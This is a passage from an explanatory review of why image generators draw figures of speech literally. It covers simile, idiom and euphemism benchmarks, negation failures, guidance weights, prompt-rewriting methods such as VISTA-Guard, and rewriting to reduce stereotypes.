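| Model | Vehicle found, first picture | Vehicle found after retries | Vehicle clearly present (rating) | Reflects the sentence (rating) |
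|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 29.8% | 12.4% | 2.27 | 3.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 32.5% | 16.8% | 2.51 | 3.16 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 34.9% | 17.8% | 2.28 | 3.48 |
| PixArt | 49.5% | 30.8% | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Qwen-Image | 61.4% | 24.4% | 3.96 | 2.85 |

Qwen-Image, the only one of the five with a full language model as its text encoder, drew the vehicle most often. A model can get a low rate by ignoring half the prompt, but Dreamlike and FLUX don't seem to have done this, because people also rated their pictures as the best match for the sentences. Across the rated pictures, the more clearly people saw the vehicle, the worse they tended to think the picture reflected the sentence (a correlation of −0.60).

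Redrawing the picture helps with many similes, but for some the model draws the vehicle nearly every time. If each Qwen-Image picture had an independent 61.4% chance of containing the vehicle, only about 5% of the sentences would fail six times in a row, but 24.4% did.

YOLO's detections agreed well with the human ratings. Pictures in which it found the vehicle averaged 4.71 for the vehicle's presence, and the others averaged 1.65. Neither method measures whether the simile caused the object to appear. A potted plant could stand near a park bench without the simile, and 23 of the sentences have "person" as the vehicle, which YOLO will find in any picture with people in it. Drawing the same scenes without the similes would have shown how often these objects appear anyway. One sentence also has clouds drifting "exactly like horses", and, as with the dragon, a detector may well find a horse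 in a good picture of such a cloud.

Wang and colleagues also tested two common automatic scores. CLIPScore estimates how well a picture fits its text, and PickScore estimates which picture people would prefer. Neither correlated meaningfully with people's ratings of how well the picture reflected the sentence. Both tended to be somewhat higher when the vehicle was clearly visible (correlations of 0.38 and 0.34). Someone who generated several pictures and kept the highest-scoring one would therefore be slightly more likely to keep one with the unwanted object.

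The two studies' rates are not comparable, because VISTA's sentences are more varied and its judge also penalises partial intrusions. Neither study covers GPT-Image-2.6 or Nano Banana 3.

### Idioms

An idiom has a fixed meaning that can't be worked out from its individual words, and VISTA's idioms were consistently difficult for all the models. The results in *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) seem at first to show the opposite. The team collected 200 idioms and put each into a sentence that doesn't explain it, such as one about a man who tells a joke to "break the ice" at a meeting. The first Nano Banana scored 89.8 out of 100 and GPT-Image-1 scored 84.1, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 44.2.

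The two results are compatible because the tests score different things. In Sun and colleagues' test, nine-tenths of the score depends on whether the picture contains what the meaning requires, which here would be people relaxing at a meeting. A picture of those people laughing around a smashed block of ice could still score well. In VISTA, too, about four in five pictures got full marks for conveying the meaning. Commercial models apparently interpret many figurative phrases correctly but draw the literal object as well.

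Image models can draw an idiom literally even when the prompt is based on an explanation of its meaning. For the dataset in *When Meaning Isn't Literal* (2026), GPT-4o turned explanations of idioms into prompts for DALL-E 3. A Hindi expression for running away translates word for word as "to become nine two eleven", and some of the pictures for it showed the sum 9 + 2 = 11. The annotators threw these out, added context to the prompts and tried again.

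The public encountered the problem in March 2023, when the Chinese company Baidu launched its chatbot ERNIE Bot. *Baidu's AI Image Generation Is a Literal Meme Machine* (Li, 2023) collected examples that users had shared. "Lion's head", a dish of large pork meatballs, came out as a lion's head in flames. The idiom "monkey year, horse month", which means some uncertain time in the future, became a monkey, a horse and a moon. Some mistakes made sense only in English. *Chinese search giant Baidu defends AI research capabilities* (Feng, 2023) reported that the bot drew the bird when asked in Chinese for the country Turkey. Users suspected that the system was translating their prompts. Baidu replied that it had developed the product entirely by itself, and by that day the bot no longer confused the bird with the country.

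### Euphemisms

A euphemism is a mild expression for something unpleasant or taboo, so it is the kind of figurative language most likely to come up with sensitive subjects. The earliest evidence comes from *Detecting Euphemisms with Literal Descriptions and Visual Imagery*, by Kesen, Erdem and colleagues (2022). They wanted to train a program to recognise euphemisms in text and thought pictures might help. They used an open-source imitation of the first DALL-E to make nine pictures for each euphemism on a list.

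For "lose one's lunch", which means to vomit, the model drew lunch. It also drew the literal meanings of "late" and "pass on". It drew "lavatory" and "senior citizen" correctly, which Kesen and colleagues attribute to each term having only one meaning. The pictures for "pro-life" and "able-body" were unrelated to either their literal or figurative meaning.

These few examples come from a model that was weak even for its time. The model also received each term alone, and nobody could know from the single word "late" that somebody has died. A fair test would use whole sentences. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022) describes a collection of real sentences with possible euphemisms and lists 58 terms that people use both literally and as euphemisms, including "late", "expecting", "pass on", "getting clean" and "go all the way". Running those sentences through current image models would take little effort,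 but none of the studies described here has done it.

Mistakes are harder to notice with euphemisms than with similes. "Birds like black arrows" mentions the birds, so even a bad picture usually includes them. "Lose one's lunch" doesn't mention vomiting, so a model that draws the lunch leaves out the subject completely. The resulting picture of, say, a plate of sandwiches may also look sensible, whereas arrows hanging in the sky are an obvious error.

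### A documented case: migration

The best-documented example on a sensitive subject comes from *Metaphor, multimodality and generative AI* (Hart, 2026), which tested two metaphors common in hostile writing about migrants. On 21 February 2026, Hart, a linguist at Lancaster University, asked Google's Gemini for fifteen images of "a migrant flood" and fifteen of "a migrant invasion". Each set contained one duplicate, which left fourteen images per set.

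Soldiers, military vehicles or drones appeared in eight of the invasion pictures and in none of the flood pictures. Water was clearly visible in at least five of the flood pictures and three of the invasion ones. In one flood picture the migrants were part of a waterfall, and in another they burst through something like a dam.

The water is weak evidence of an error, because five against three is a small difference and "a migrant flood" could mean a real flood that has hit a group of migrants. The soldiers are more troubling. When someone calls migration an invasion, others can dispute the comparison, but a realistic picture with troops in it presents the invasion as an actual event. All fourteen pictures in a set also came from one request, so they aren't fourteen separate trials. Hart treated this as a pilot, and the larger study that followed also found significant differences between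 the two metaphors.

### Constructed cases: death, illness and sex

The wording of euphemisms in stories and health materials is well documented, but how image models draw them is not. *Characterizing the Language Used to Discuss Death in Family Meetings* covers conversations between hospital staff and the families of critically ill infants. Of 406 references to death, 106 (26%) were figurative, most often "pass away" and "not make it". Families used these expressions more than clinicians did. In *Culturally Informed Communication of Neonatal Death in Chinese Neonatal Intensive Care Units*, every clinician interviewed avoided words for death. One said that a child "had found relief", and another compared a baby's lungs to "a torn balloon".

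The sentences in the table are invented, except for the balloon comparison, which adapts that clinician's words. The last column describes what a literal picture would contain, and no one has tested how often a model would draw it.

| Where it might appear | Sentence | What a literal picture would show |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | "She still wore her late husband's coat." | A living man hurrying to catch a train |
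| Leaflet for bereaved parents | "His lungs were like a torn balloon." | A burst party balloon beside an incubator |
| Leaflet about addiction | "Getting clean takes time." | Someone in a bath or shower |
| Teenage fiction | "They didn't go all the way that night." | A couple who stop halfway along a road |
| Picture book | "Grandma has gone to sleep for ever." | An old woman asleep in bed |

The couple on the road is silly, and the husband would confuse readers more than hurt them. A party balloon in a leaflet for parents whose baby has died would be cruel. The bath could add nudity to a leaflet about addiction, combining literal interpretation with another error, in which models sometimes make suggestive pictures from ordinary words.

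The sleeping grandmother is the hardest case, because the picture matches the sentence and could still do harm. According to *Current Grief Support in Pediatric Palliative Care*, euphemisms such as "sleeping" often confuse children with a dying sibling and can create new fears. After a clinician compared dying to falling asleep, one teenager became so afraid of never waking up that she needed medication for sleep and anxiety. Clinicians encourage families to say "death", "dying" and "dead" instead. An illustration of a peaceful sleeper would reinforce the confusion, and a better image model wouldn't help unless the text changed.

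Drawing the blunt meaning isn't always right either. Someone who writes "lost his lunch" in a leaflet about chemotherapy has chosen not to describe vomit, and a graphic picture would undo that choice. For "she passed away", many illustrators would avoid both a body and a road leading into the distance, and might draw a family around a table with an empty chair. V-Score has no question about tact, so a picture of a corpse could get full marks for tenor, vehicle, scene and meaning.

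Sometimes the user wants a metaphor drawn literally. In *Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models for Self-expression of Mental Distress* (2025), researchers used GPT-4o to make images that would help international students explain their feelings to English-speaking helpers. One of the prompt templates explicitly allows a metaphor as the theme. For a student who feels as if they are drowning, a picture of deep water may convey the feeling better than an accurate portrait of someone at a desk. But if the student wrote "I'm at the end of my rope" to mean they were exhausted, a picture with a rope in it could lead a counsellor to think of suicide.

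## Why image models take words literally

The prompts "birds like black arrows" and "a street with no cars" each name an object that should not appear in the picture, and only one short word, "like" or "no", excludes it. That word can lose its effect when the model learns from captions, encodes the prompt or generates the picture, and the usual tests seldom penalise models for this.

### Captions name what is in the picture

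Most captions describe visible things, so they do little to teach a model that a noun may be there only for comparison. *Language Does More Than Describe* (Kleinlein, Luna-Jiménez and Fernández-Martínez, 2022) compared four collections of training captions with three collections of writing about art and photography. The writing about art used more abstract words and had almost twice the share of subjective terms (0.41 against 0.22). The study also used briefs from photography contests as prompts. One began "Like a hammer and nails" and asked for any two things that go together. The contestants thought of other pairs, while the models seemed to follow only the literal words.

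This is weak evidence about figurative speech in particular, because Kleinlein and colleagues measured how abstract, emotional and subjective the words were but didn't count similes or metaphors. They also didn't test whether training a model on different captions would make its pictures less literal.

OpenAI moved DALL-E 3's training text further towards plain description. Captions from the web often leave out the obvious or have little to do with the picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) shows a photo of a quilt and an iron, originally captioned "is he finished...just about!" OpenAI's captioning model replaced this with a description of the patchwork, the colours and the steam. Such synthetic captions made up 95% of DALL-E 3's training text.

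After this change, an object named in the text was more likely to appear in the picture, which should help with ordinary prompts. There is little sign of the harm it should do with similes. In the VISTA test, DALL-E 3 left the simile's vehicle out of about as many pictures as DALL-E 2 did. The synthetic captions also aren't strictly literal. One describes a bathroom with "glass-like panels" and a "serene and relaxing ambiance".

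The closest thing to an experiment on captions is *Mining Contextualized Visual Associations from Images for Creativity Understanding* by Sahu, Ananthram and McKeown (2025). They used AI models to write 1.7 million new captions for existing photographs, at five levels of abstraction. For a photo originally captioned "A person on a surfboard about to hit a wave", the caption at the most abstract level was "Pausing at the wave's edge, a surfer rides time."

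The researchers tested these captions on OpenCLIP, an open model that scores how well a text fits a picture. It scored the original caption above the most abstract one 80% of the time, nearly as often as it scored the original above a caption naming an object that wasn't in the picture. It did no better than chance at scoring the abstract caption above the false one.

Sahu and colleagues then trained a small part of OpenCLIP on their captions and had it choose between an apt illustration of a metaphor and an overly literal one. Before training, it chose the apt picture 43% of the time. Training on the mildest captions, which mostly swapped in near-synonyms, raised this to 59%, but training on the most abstract ones raised it only to 50%. Only two of the five caption levels made a significant difference. Caption wording can therefore make a model that matches images with text less literal,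 though more abstract captions aren't always better. The studies described here don't include the same experiment on an image generator.

### Word order, double meanings and negation

OpenCLIP is a version of CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021 that many early image generators used as their text encoder. During training, CLIP learns to match pictures with captions in a batch. If only one picture in the batch shows a horse, CLIP can find its caption by the word "horse", so the rest of the caption hardly matters.

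Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, found that word order matters little when models match captions to pictures. CLIP and three similar models did almost as well when the words in the captions were shuffled. When order was the only clue, as in thousands of pairs like "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", most of the models scored near or below the 50% expected by chance. CLIP also chose the right caption only 62% of the time when the wrong caption swapped two objects' adjectives, although a similar model, BLIP, reached 88%.

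CLIP probably doesn't ignore word order completely. An encoder that did would produce the same numbers for "birds like black arrows" and "arrows like black birds". According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), CLIP ignores structure when it compares text with pictures but not when it handles text alone.

Words with two senses caused a different error. For *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) wrote 17 prompts containing such words and made 12 pictures for each. DALL-E 2 drew both senses in 80.3% of the pictures. For example, "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and a baseball bat. The same happened with some prompts that used slang or idioms, such as "a banker collecting dough" and "a person with chicken legs". The single word "date" tended to produce a romantic couple holding the fruit.

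Rassin and colleagues chose prompts that provoke the error, so 80.3% is not a general rate. They rarely saw it when the prompt was more specific, as in "a fruit bat". In their oddest result, a prompt for a construction site and a tall bird with long legs and a long neck led DALL-E 2 to draw a construction crane as well as the bird, although the prompt did not contain the word "crane". The model seems to have linked the description to the word "crane", and that word to the machine. A filter that checked only for ambiguous words in the prompt would have missed this.

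CLIP and similar models also handle negation poorly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on 79,000 examples and found that they often performed at chance level.

### What newer encoders have fixed

Many newer generators use a language model as their text encoder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this would help with relations between objects, and newer models do follow ordinary requests much better. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on 4,800 prompts and found that negation has not improved in the same way. The table shows how often five of these models produced a correct picture for prompts with a single requirement, either positive ("a red cup") or negated ("a non-red cup"). A picture without a cup counted as a failure in both cases.

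| Model | Positive requirement | Negated requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP, and Qwen-Image uses a full language model. Qwen-Image met the positive requirement nearly twice as often but the negated one less often. A model that ignores the colour will usually draw a cup that isn't red and pass by luck, so the older model's higher score on the negated requirement doesn't show that it handles "non-red" better. Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge that they would need prompts with no colour to distinguish lucky passes from real ones.

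Across all eleven models, accuracy for colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the requirement was negated. Luck can't explain these failures, because if the models had ignored the phrase "non-red", most of the cups would have been some other colour. Evidently, "non" did little to change the usual effect of "red".

The researchers also replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder with a version of CLIP trained to handle negation. Overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs used different generator settings, so they aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a better encoder alone is not enough.

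*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) used more natural wording, such as "a desk without a lamp". FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image made pictures from 300 pairs of prompts, one positive and one negated, and people judged the pictures without seeing the prompts. The excluded thing was still visible in 87.3% of the pictures from the negated prompts, although the raters often disagreed with one another, so the exact figure is uncertain. The thing appeared for the negated prompt but not for the positive one in only 3 of 600 cases.

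In automatic scoring of a much larger set, opposites such as "dirty" worked better than phrases such as "no streetlights". This may be because the models respond mainly to content words, and "dirty" names something they can draw. The same explanation fits the autism study, in which asking for a picture "without using a puzzle theme" still produced puzzles.

Wang and colleagues investigated whether literal readings come from the encoder or the generator, using Diffusion Lens, a tool that makes pictures from the encoder's intermediate layers. With the CLIP encoders in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the vehicle of the simile (the thing used as the comparison, such as the potted plant) appeared almost from the first layer. With Qwen-Image's language model, it first appeared about two-thirds of the way through on average, even though the later layers should represent the sentence's meaning,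 and it usually stayed in the finished picture.

The researchers then gave the generator the output of an earlier encoder layer whenever the vehicle had appeared. In PixArt, this cut the share of pictures with the vehicle to 17.6%, well below the share after changing only the noise. The encoder's output therefore contributes to the error. But an earlier layer may contain less of the prompt, so the plant could disappear along with other details. The human ratings cover only the first pictures, so they don't show whether this happened.

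### How guidance exaggerates the words

The generator starts from noise and removes some of it at each step, based on a prediction of what is noise and what is picture. Many models make this prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerate the difference. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced this method, called classifier-free guidance, in 2021. In its common form, the formula is:

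*n* = *n*₀ + *w*(*n*₁ − *n*₀)

Here *n*₀ is the prediction without the prompt, *n*₁ is the prediction with it, and *w* is the guidance weight. Each prediction is a long list of numbers. Suppose one of them is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A weight of 1 gives 0.5, the same as no guidance. A weight of 4.5 gives 0.2 + 4.5 × 0.3 = 1.55, which moves the number in the same direction but 4.5 times as far.

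For whole pictures, the effect is roughly as follows, where *p*₀ is how common a kind of picture is without the prompt and *p*₁ is how common it is with the prompt:

new share ∝ *p*₀ × (*p*₁/*p*₀)^*w*

Suppose arrows appear in 1% of the model's pictures without a prompt, and in 10% with the prompt "birds like black arrows" and no guidance. The prompt makes arrows ten times as common, and the formula raises this factor of ten to the power *w*. It does the same with the factors for other pictures, then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%.

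| Guidance weight | Pictures with arrows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4.5 | 99.8% |

Without guidance, this model draws the arrows only one time in ten. With a guidance weight of 4.5, it almost always draws them. Guidance favours whatever is more common in pictures for the prompt than in pictures generally, and arrows are so rare generally that even a small chance of them is a large increase. Guidance would exaggerate a default in the same way. If the word "engineer" makes men more common than they are in the model's other pictures, guidance makes them more common still.

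These percentages are invented, and real generators follow the second formula only approximately. Guidance can't create the error by itself. If the encoder's output had captured that arrows don't belong in the scene, the prompt would make them rarer and guidance would make them rarer still.

Some current open models still use guidance, but it's unclear from the OpenAI and Google documents cited here whether GPT-Image-2.6 and Nano Banana 3 do. Wang and colleagues set the guidance weight to 4.5 for all five of their models, including Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, so their results can't show how much guidance contributes to literal pictures. Running the same similes at several weights would be an easy way to find out.

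Guidance also makes "negative prompts" possible. The user lists unwanted things in a separate field, and the prediction for that list replaces *n*₀, so the generator moves away from them. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that this works without the model interpreting a negation. A negative prompt could keep the arrows out of the sky, but it might not suit the island shaped like a dragon, because steering away from "dragon" could also remove the outline the writer wanted.

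### What training and testing reward

Developers use automatic scores of how well a picture fits its prompt to compare models and sometimes to train them. Ma and colleagues point out that showing the arrows can raise a picture's result on most of these scores.

Elfatairy and colleagues compared six similarity and reward scores, including PickScore, with human judgments of 600 pictures. The best had a rank correlation of only 0.277 with the human scores, and none could detect whether a negated requirement was met. Eight large vision-language models did much better, with a correlation of up to 0.633, but all eight agreed with people less often when the question was negative ("is the bench non-wooden?") than when it was positive ("is the bench wooden?"). A developer who used such a model as a judge would need to phrase every question positively.

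A bias towards literal text in CLIP may also have influenced the choice of training captions. Betker and colleagues trained models on several mixtures of human and synthetic captions and compared the models' CLIP scores, which rose with the share of synthetic captions. Sahu and colleagues' results suggest that models like CLIP favour literal descriptions. The scores may therefore have favoured the mixture that made the image model more literal, although synthetic captions were also more accurate, which is a good reason to choose them.

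There is strong evidence that common scores fail to detect these errors. It is less clear that using the scores as training rewards has made the models more literal, because none of these studies compares a model trained with such a reward to the same model trained without it.

### What an illustrator would infer

A human illustrator who receives the line about birds and arrows will ask what the writer meant by it. The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of reasoning in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is trying to cooperate, and that they use this assumption to work out what the speaker means. Cooperative speakers broadly follow four maxims:

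- **Quantity:** give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** say only what you believe to be true.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear and orderly.

When a sentence seems to break a maxim, the reader looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. "The island was a fat dragon" is literally false, so the writer must mean something else, probably the island's shape. "Birds like black arrows" is literally true, since any two things are alike in some way. The maxim of relation leads the reader to look for a relevant likeness, such as the birds' speed or their outline against the sky.

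The maxim of quantity helps to explain silence. Someone who commissions a picture of a kitchen doesn't mention the sink, because everyone expects one. If the same client doesn't mention the doctor's race, there are several possible reasons. It may seem obvious to the client, it may not matter, or the client may not have thought about it. An illustrator can consider which is likely, or ask. (Illustrators have stereotypes too, so their guesses may be no better than a model's. Their advantage is that they can notice they are guessing.)

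An image model trained on captions learns a simpler rule, to draw the sort of picture that usually goes with the text. Objects named in a caption are usually in the picture, so the model takes the words literally and draws the arrows. Details missing from a caption are usually ones its writer found normal. Betker and colleagues list sinks in kitchens among the things people leave out, and the captions that didn't mention a mechanic's gender mostly belonged to pictures of men. When a prompt leaves out a detail, the model therefore fills it in with whatever was normal in those pictures.

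This rule also ignores a difference between captions and prompts. A caption accompanies a picture, so its writer can safely leave out anything the reader can see, such as a doctor's race. A prompt is written before the picture exists. If it doesn't mention the doctor's race, the model fills in that detail as if the prompt described an existing picture.

This account is an interpretation that no experiment described here tests directly. It explains why the same systems make two opposite errors, but it can't fully explain the literal ones. Ma and colleagues told their models to use the figurative meaning as guidance, which should have made the writer's intention plain, but the scores hardly changed. The "same-sex couple" pictures also look more like a reaction to one word than a failure to work out why the user chose it.

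### Whether scale or built-in reasoning solves the problem

Early results made literalness look like a lack of ability, which could mean that only small or old models have this fault. In *IRFL*, Yosef, Bitton and Shahaf (2023) gave vision-language models a figure of speech and four pictures, and asked them to choose the picture that best showed its meaning. On idioms, the best model was right 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected by chance, while people were right 97% of the time. When the models were wrong, they chose a partly literal picture in 92% to 100% of cases.

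The test's design partly explains that last figure, because the other wrong options were unrelated pictures that were easy to reject. When all three wrong options were unrelated and the models were also given the idiom's definition, they chose correctly 58% to 71% of the time. They could connect an idiom with its meaning to some extent, but when one of the pictures contained an object named in the idiom, they usually chose that picture.

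Larger and newer models are much better at showing what an idiom means, as the high scores of Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1 on *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun and colleagues) indicate. But those scores depend mainly on whether the picture conveys the meaning, so a picture with a stray literal object can still score well.

The evidence is less encouraging when a prompt asks a model to leave something out. Gautam and colleagues measured how strongly a thing appeared when the prompt asked for it, then subtracted how strongly it appeared when the prompt excluded it. A perfect model would score 1. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while three open models averaged 0.027 on the same prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image also scored about 0.09, and Midjourney 7 did no better than the open models on the prompts it received. The automatic scoring misses many successes that people notice, so the comparison between models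 is more reliable than the low scores themselves. Most of the commercial models' advantage came from making the unwanted thing less prominent rather than removing it.

Larger models can handle negation better. FLUX.2-dev met the negated requirement 42.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the smaller FLUX.2-klein, though their positive scores were close. The two models also differ in other ways, so size may not be the only reason. For vision-language models that answer questions about pictures, *NegVQA* (2025) found that performance on negation first fell and then rose as the models grew.

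As models grow, they could make more of these errors for a while, because a model can't misuse a word that has no effect on its output. Rassin and colleagues saw signs of this in 2022. DALL-E mini, a much smaller model than DALL-E 2, drew only the common meaning of an ambiguous word. Stable Diffusion made the double-meaning error less often, in part because it often ignored the prompt. Elfatairy and colleagues found a similar pattern with colour. Models met positive requirements about colour more reliably than any others, but their accuracy on colour also fell the most when the requirement was negated.

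Some commercial models now also reason in text before they draw and check the result afterwards. Nano Banana Pro does this, yet in VISTA it kept the vehicle out of the picture no more often than DALL-E 2, which is three years older and has no such step. Unreliable self-checks may be part of the reason. *Banana100* (2026) collected summaries of Nano Banana Pro's reasoning as it repeatedly copied pictures. In rare cases the model found a mismatch with the prompt and tried again. More often it approved the result with full confidence, even when the picture completely failed to match. Copying pictures differs from illustrating a simile, and the summaries leave out most of the reasoning, so this only shows that a built-in check can miss obvious failures.

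Results from 2025 and 2026 therefore don't suggest that scale or reasoning has removed the problem, although none of them covers GPT-Image-2.6 or Nano Banana 3. Models may now understand the sentence but fail to draw what it means. Ma and colleagues rely on language models' ability to pick out the tenor and vehicle of a comparison from the prompt alone, so a reasoning model may interpret "like black arrows" correctly in its text and still draw an arrow. Researchers could check this by comparing the model's written interpretation of each simile with the picture it then makes.

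## Rewriting a prompt into a constrained description

Image models use their defaults for details a prompt leaves out, and they tend to draw whatever it names. The usual remedy is to have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. A constrained description is a rewritten prompt that states who and what is in the scene, how the people are related, and what must not appear.

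OpenAI made prompt rewriting a standard step with DALL-E 3 in 2023. It had trained the model on long, detailed captions, so GPT-4 expanded users' short prompts into similar text.

*I Spy a Metaphor* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2023) tested rewriting on figurative language. For "My bedroom is a pig sty", DALL-E 2 drew pink bedrooms with hardly any mess, sometimes with a toy pig. The researchers had GPT-3 list the objects to include and the implied meaning before it wrote a description. This produced a bedroom strewn with clothes and garbage, with a pig rooting in the middle. Experts made small edits to 29% of the descriptions.

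Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the pig because they wanted visual metaphors, but someone illustrating a novel would usually want the mess without it. Rewriting can therefore cause or prevent vehicle intrusion (drawing the thing used as a comparison), depending on the instructions.

### The procedure

The steps below combine methods that researchers have mostly tested separately. No study described here has tested the whole sequence.

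1. List the details that the picture has to show but the prompt leaves open, and mark any phrase that the user doesn't mean literally.
2. Pick out the open details where a wrong guess could demean, sexualise or hurt someone. Leave the others, such as the furniture, to the image generator.
3. If a single answer would change the whole picture, ask the user for it.
4. Copy across everything that the user specified.
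5. State how the people are related, how old they are, what they are wearing and how close together they are.
6. Settle open details of identity, such as race and gender, by a random draw from the values that fit the scene.
7. Turn figures of speech into colour, shape, light or mood.
8. Write a separate list of things that must not appear.
9. Generate the picture and check it against the description and the list.
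10. If it fails, correct the description and try again. After two or three failures, go back to the user.

Step 6 uses a random draw because a language model that rewrites prompts can add its own stereotypes. The words "that fit the scene" also matter because a portrait of a medieval English king leaves fewer details open than a portrait of an accountant.

### A worked example

The prompt "a teacher comforting a student after a loss" specifies two roles and an action. The word "loss" may be a euphemism for a death or refer to a football match, which would call for very different pictures, so the rewriter should ask which the user means. If the user replies that the student's grandfather has died and that the picture is for a guide for secondary-school staff, the rewriter also learns the student's rough age.

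The final description could be:

> In a classroom with the door open, a teacher comforts a 14-year-old pupil who has been crying. The teacher is a Black woman of about 50 in a cardigan and trousers. The pupil is a white boy in a school jumper and trousers. They sit on separate chairs, about a metre apart, facing each other. She leans forward to listen and holds out a box of tissues. He looks down, sad and tired. The light is soft and grey.

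| Addition | Reason |
|---|---|
| Both ages | "Student" could mean a small child or an adult, and two people of similar age could look like a couple. |
| Classroom and school jumper | They show that the two know each other through school. |
| Open door, separate chairs, a metre apart | They make the meeting look less private and less intimate. |
| Box of tissues | The teacher still has to be comforting the pupil, and this shows it without an embrace. |
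| Cardigan, jumper and trousers | They leave less room for revealing clothes. |
| Race and gender | A random draw replaces the model's default. |
| Crying, lowered eyes, grey light | They turn "loss" into expression and mood. |

A hand on the shoulder is also an ordinary way to comfort a pupil. The description leaves it out because touch is easy to misread, but a user who wants it should get it.

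The description leaves out the grandfather because a model that draws what the prompt names might put an old man in the classroom. The picture can't show who has died, so that information has to go in the guide's text.

The list of things that must not appear would include a coffin, a gravestone, a hospital bed, a trophy and an embrace. It stays out of the description because image models handle negation poorly. Training captions may be part of the reason. The caption-writing instructions in *SeFi-Image* (2026) forbid any mention of absent things, so training on such captions gives a model few examples of negation. If the generator has a separate field for negative prompts, the list can go there. Otherwise it is useful only for checking the finished picture.

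### Naming the figure of speech

Ma and colleagues provide the cleanest test of rewriting. They built VISTA, a benchmark of figurative sentences, and VISTA-Guard, a set of instructions for a language model. The model first checks whether a prompt contains a figure of speech whose vehicle (the thing used for comparison) should not appear in the image. If so, it identifies the vehicle and the tenor (the thing being described) from the prompt alone. It then writes notes that keep the tenor as the subject, discourage the image generator from drawing the vehicle, and convey the vehicle's qualities through attributes such as colour, shape, texture or posture. The generator receives these notes along with the original prompt. The instructions tell the language model to leave literal prompts and deliberate visual puns unchanged.

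The researchers compared VISTA-Guard with three other kinds of prompt, using the same sentences and five image models. The last column shows the change on the question about keeping the vehicle out, which is scored from 0 to 3.

| Prompt | Average V-Score | Change | Change on the vehicle question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 78.7 | – | – |
| Plain request to illustrate the sentence | 78.5 | −0.2 | not given |
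| Standard instructions plus a general warning | 80.0 | +1.3 | −0.04 |
| VISTA-Guard | 86.6 | +7.9 | +1.08 |

The general warning added about 80 words to the prompt. It instructed the models not to add unrelated objects, or even to turn poetic language into extra objects, yet the vehicle appeared about as often as before. Evidently, length and general caution were not enough, and the prompt had to specify which word was the vehicle and how to use it.

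For the sentence comparing a sunset to wine, VISTA-Guard removed the wine glass and kept the crimson sky, raising the score from 80 to 100. Average gains ranged from 5.2 points for Grok Imagine to 9.9 for GPT-Image-2, but some pictures still failed.

The averages also imply that the pictures got slightly worse in other respects. The vehicle question makes up 30% of the V-Score, so a rise of 1.08 out of 3 should add 100 × 0.3 × 1.08/3 = 10.8 points. The total rose by only 7.9, so the pictures must have lost about 3 points on the other three questions. The same calculation gives a loss for each of the five models. Some loss of meaning is understandable, because a glass of wine does help to convey that a sunset is like wine.

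It is less clear why VISTA-Guard works. Its notes name the vehicle and discourage drawing it, but they also give the generator colours and shapes to draw instead. Image models handle negation badly, so the effect may come mostly from the replacement. Comparing notes that only forbid the vehicle with notes that only describe the colours and shapes would show which part matters more.

### Rewriting to reduce stereotypes

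Rewriting can also make the people in pictures more varied. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) gave 41 prompts to four language models, which could write four different versions of each. Three open image generators then made four pictures per prompt, both with and without rewriting.

When a language model rewrote the prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of people at work, the share of non-white people rose from 25.4% to between 47.5% and 56.9%, depending on the language model. The share of women rose from 39.0% to between 44.1% and 49.1%. The overall share of women understates the change, because the original pictures of a job often showed only men or only women. For twelve job prompts, all four original pictures showed the same gender. After rewriting, the number of prompts whose pictures lacked the under-represented gender fell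 to zero with Claude, one with ChatGPT, two with Mistral and seven with Llama.

Much of this variety presumably comes from having four different prompts, for example two that specify a male doctor and two that specify a female one.

Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, measured stereotypes more broadly. They wrote a checklist for each of three kinds of prompt, with questions such as whether the clothing or the props reinforce a negative stereotype. Their Social Stereotype Index is the share of questions answered "yes":

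SSI = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of questions and *x*ᵢ is 1 if the stereotype is present and 0 if not. The checklist for nationalities has 12 questions, so a picture with four stereotypes scores 0.33.

The researchers ran 100 short prompts through DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI's Core model, then had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts and ran the rewritten versions. The index fell from 0.36 to 0.14 (61%) for nationalities, from 0.35 to 0.11 (69%) for jobs and from 0.37 to 0.18 (51%) for adjectives such as "beautiful".

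The pictures also became more generic. GPT-4o turned "a photo of a Bangladeshi person" into a portrait of a confident, smartly dressed person in a city. The original pictures had often shown markets and rural settings, so this replaces one default with another. The index would not detect the new default because it counts only negative stereotypes.

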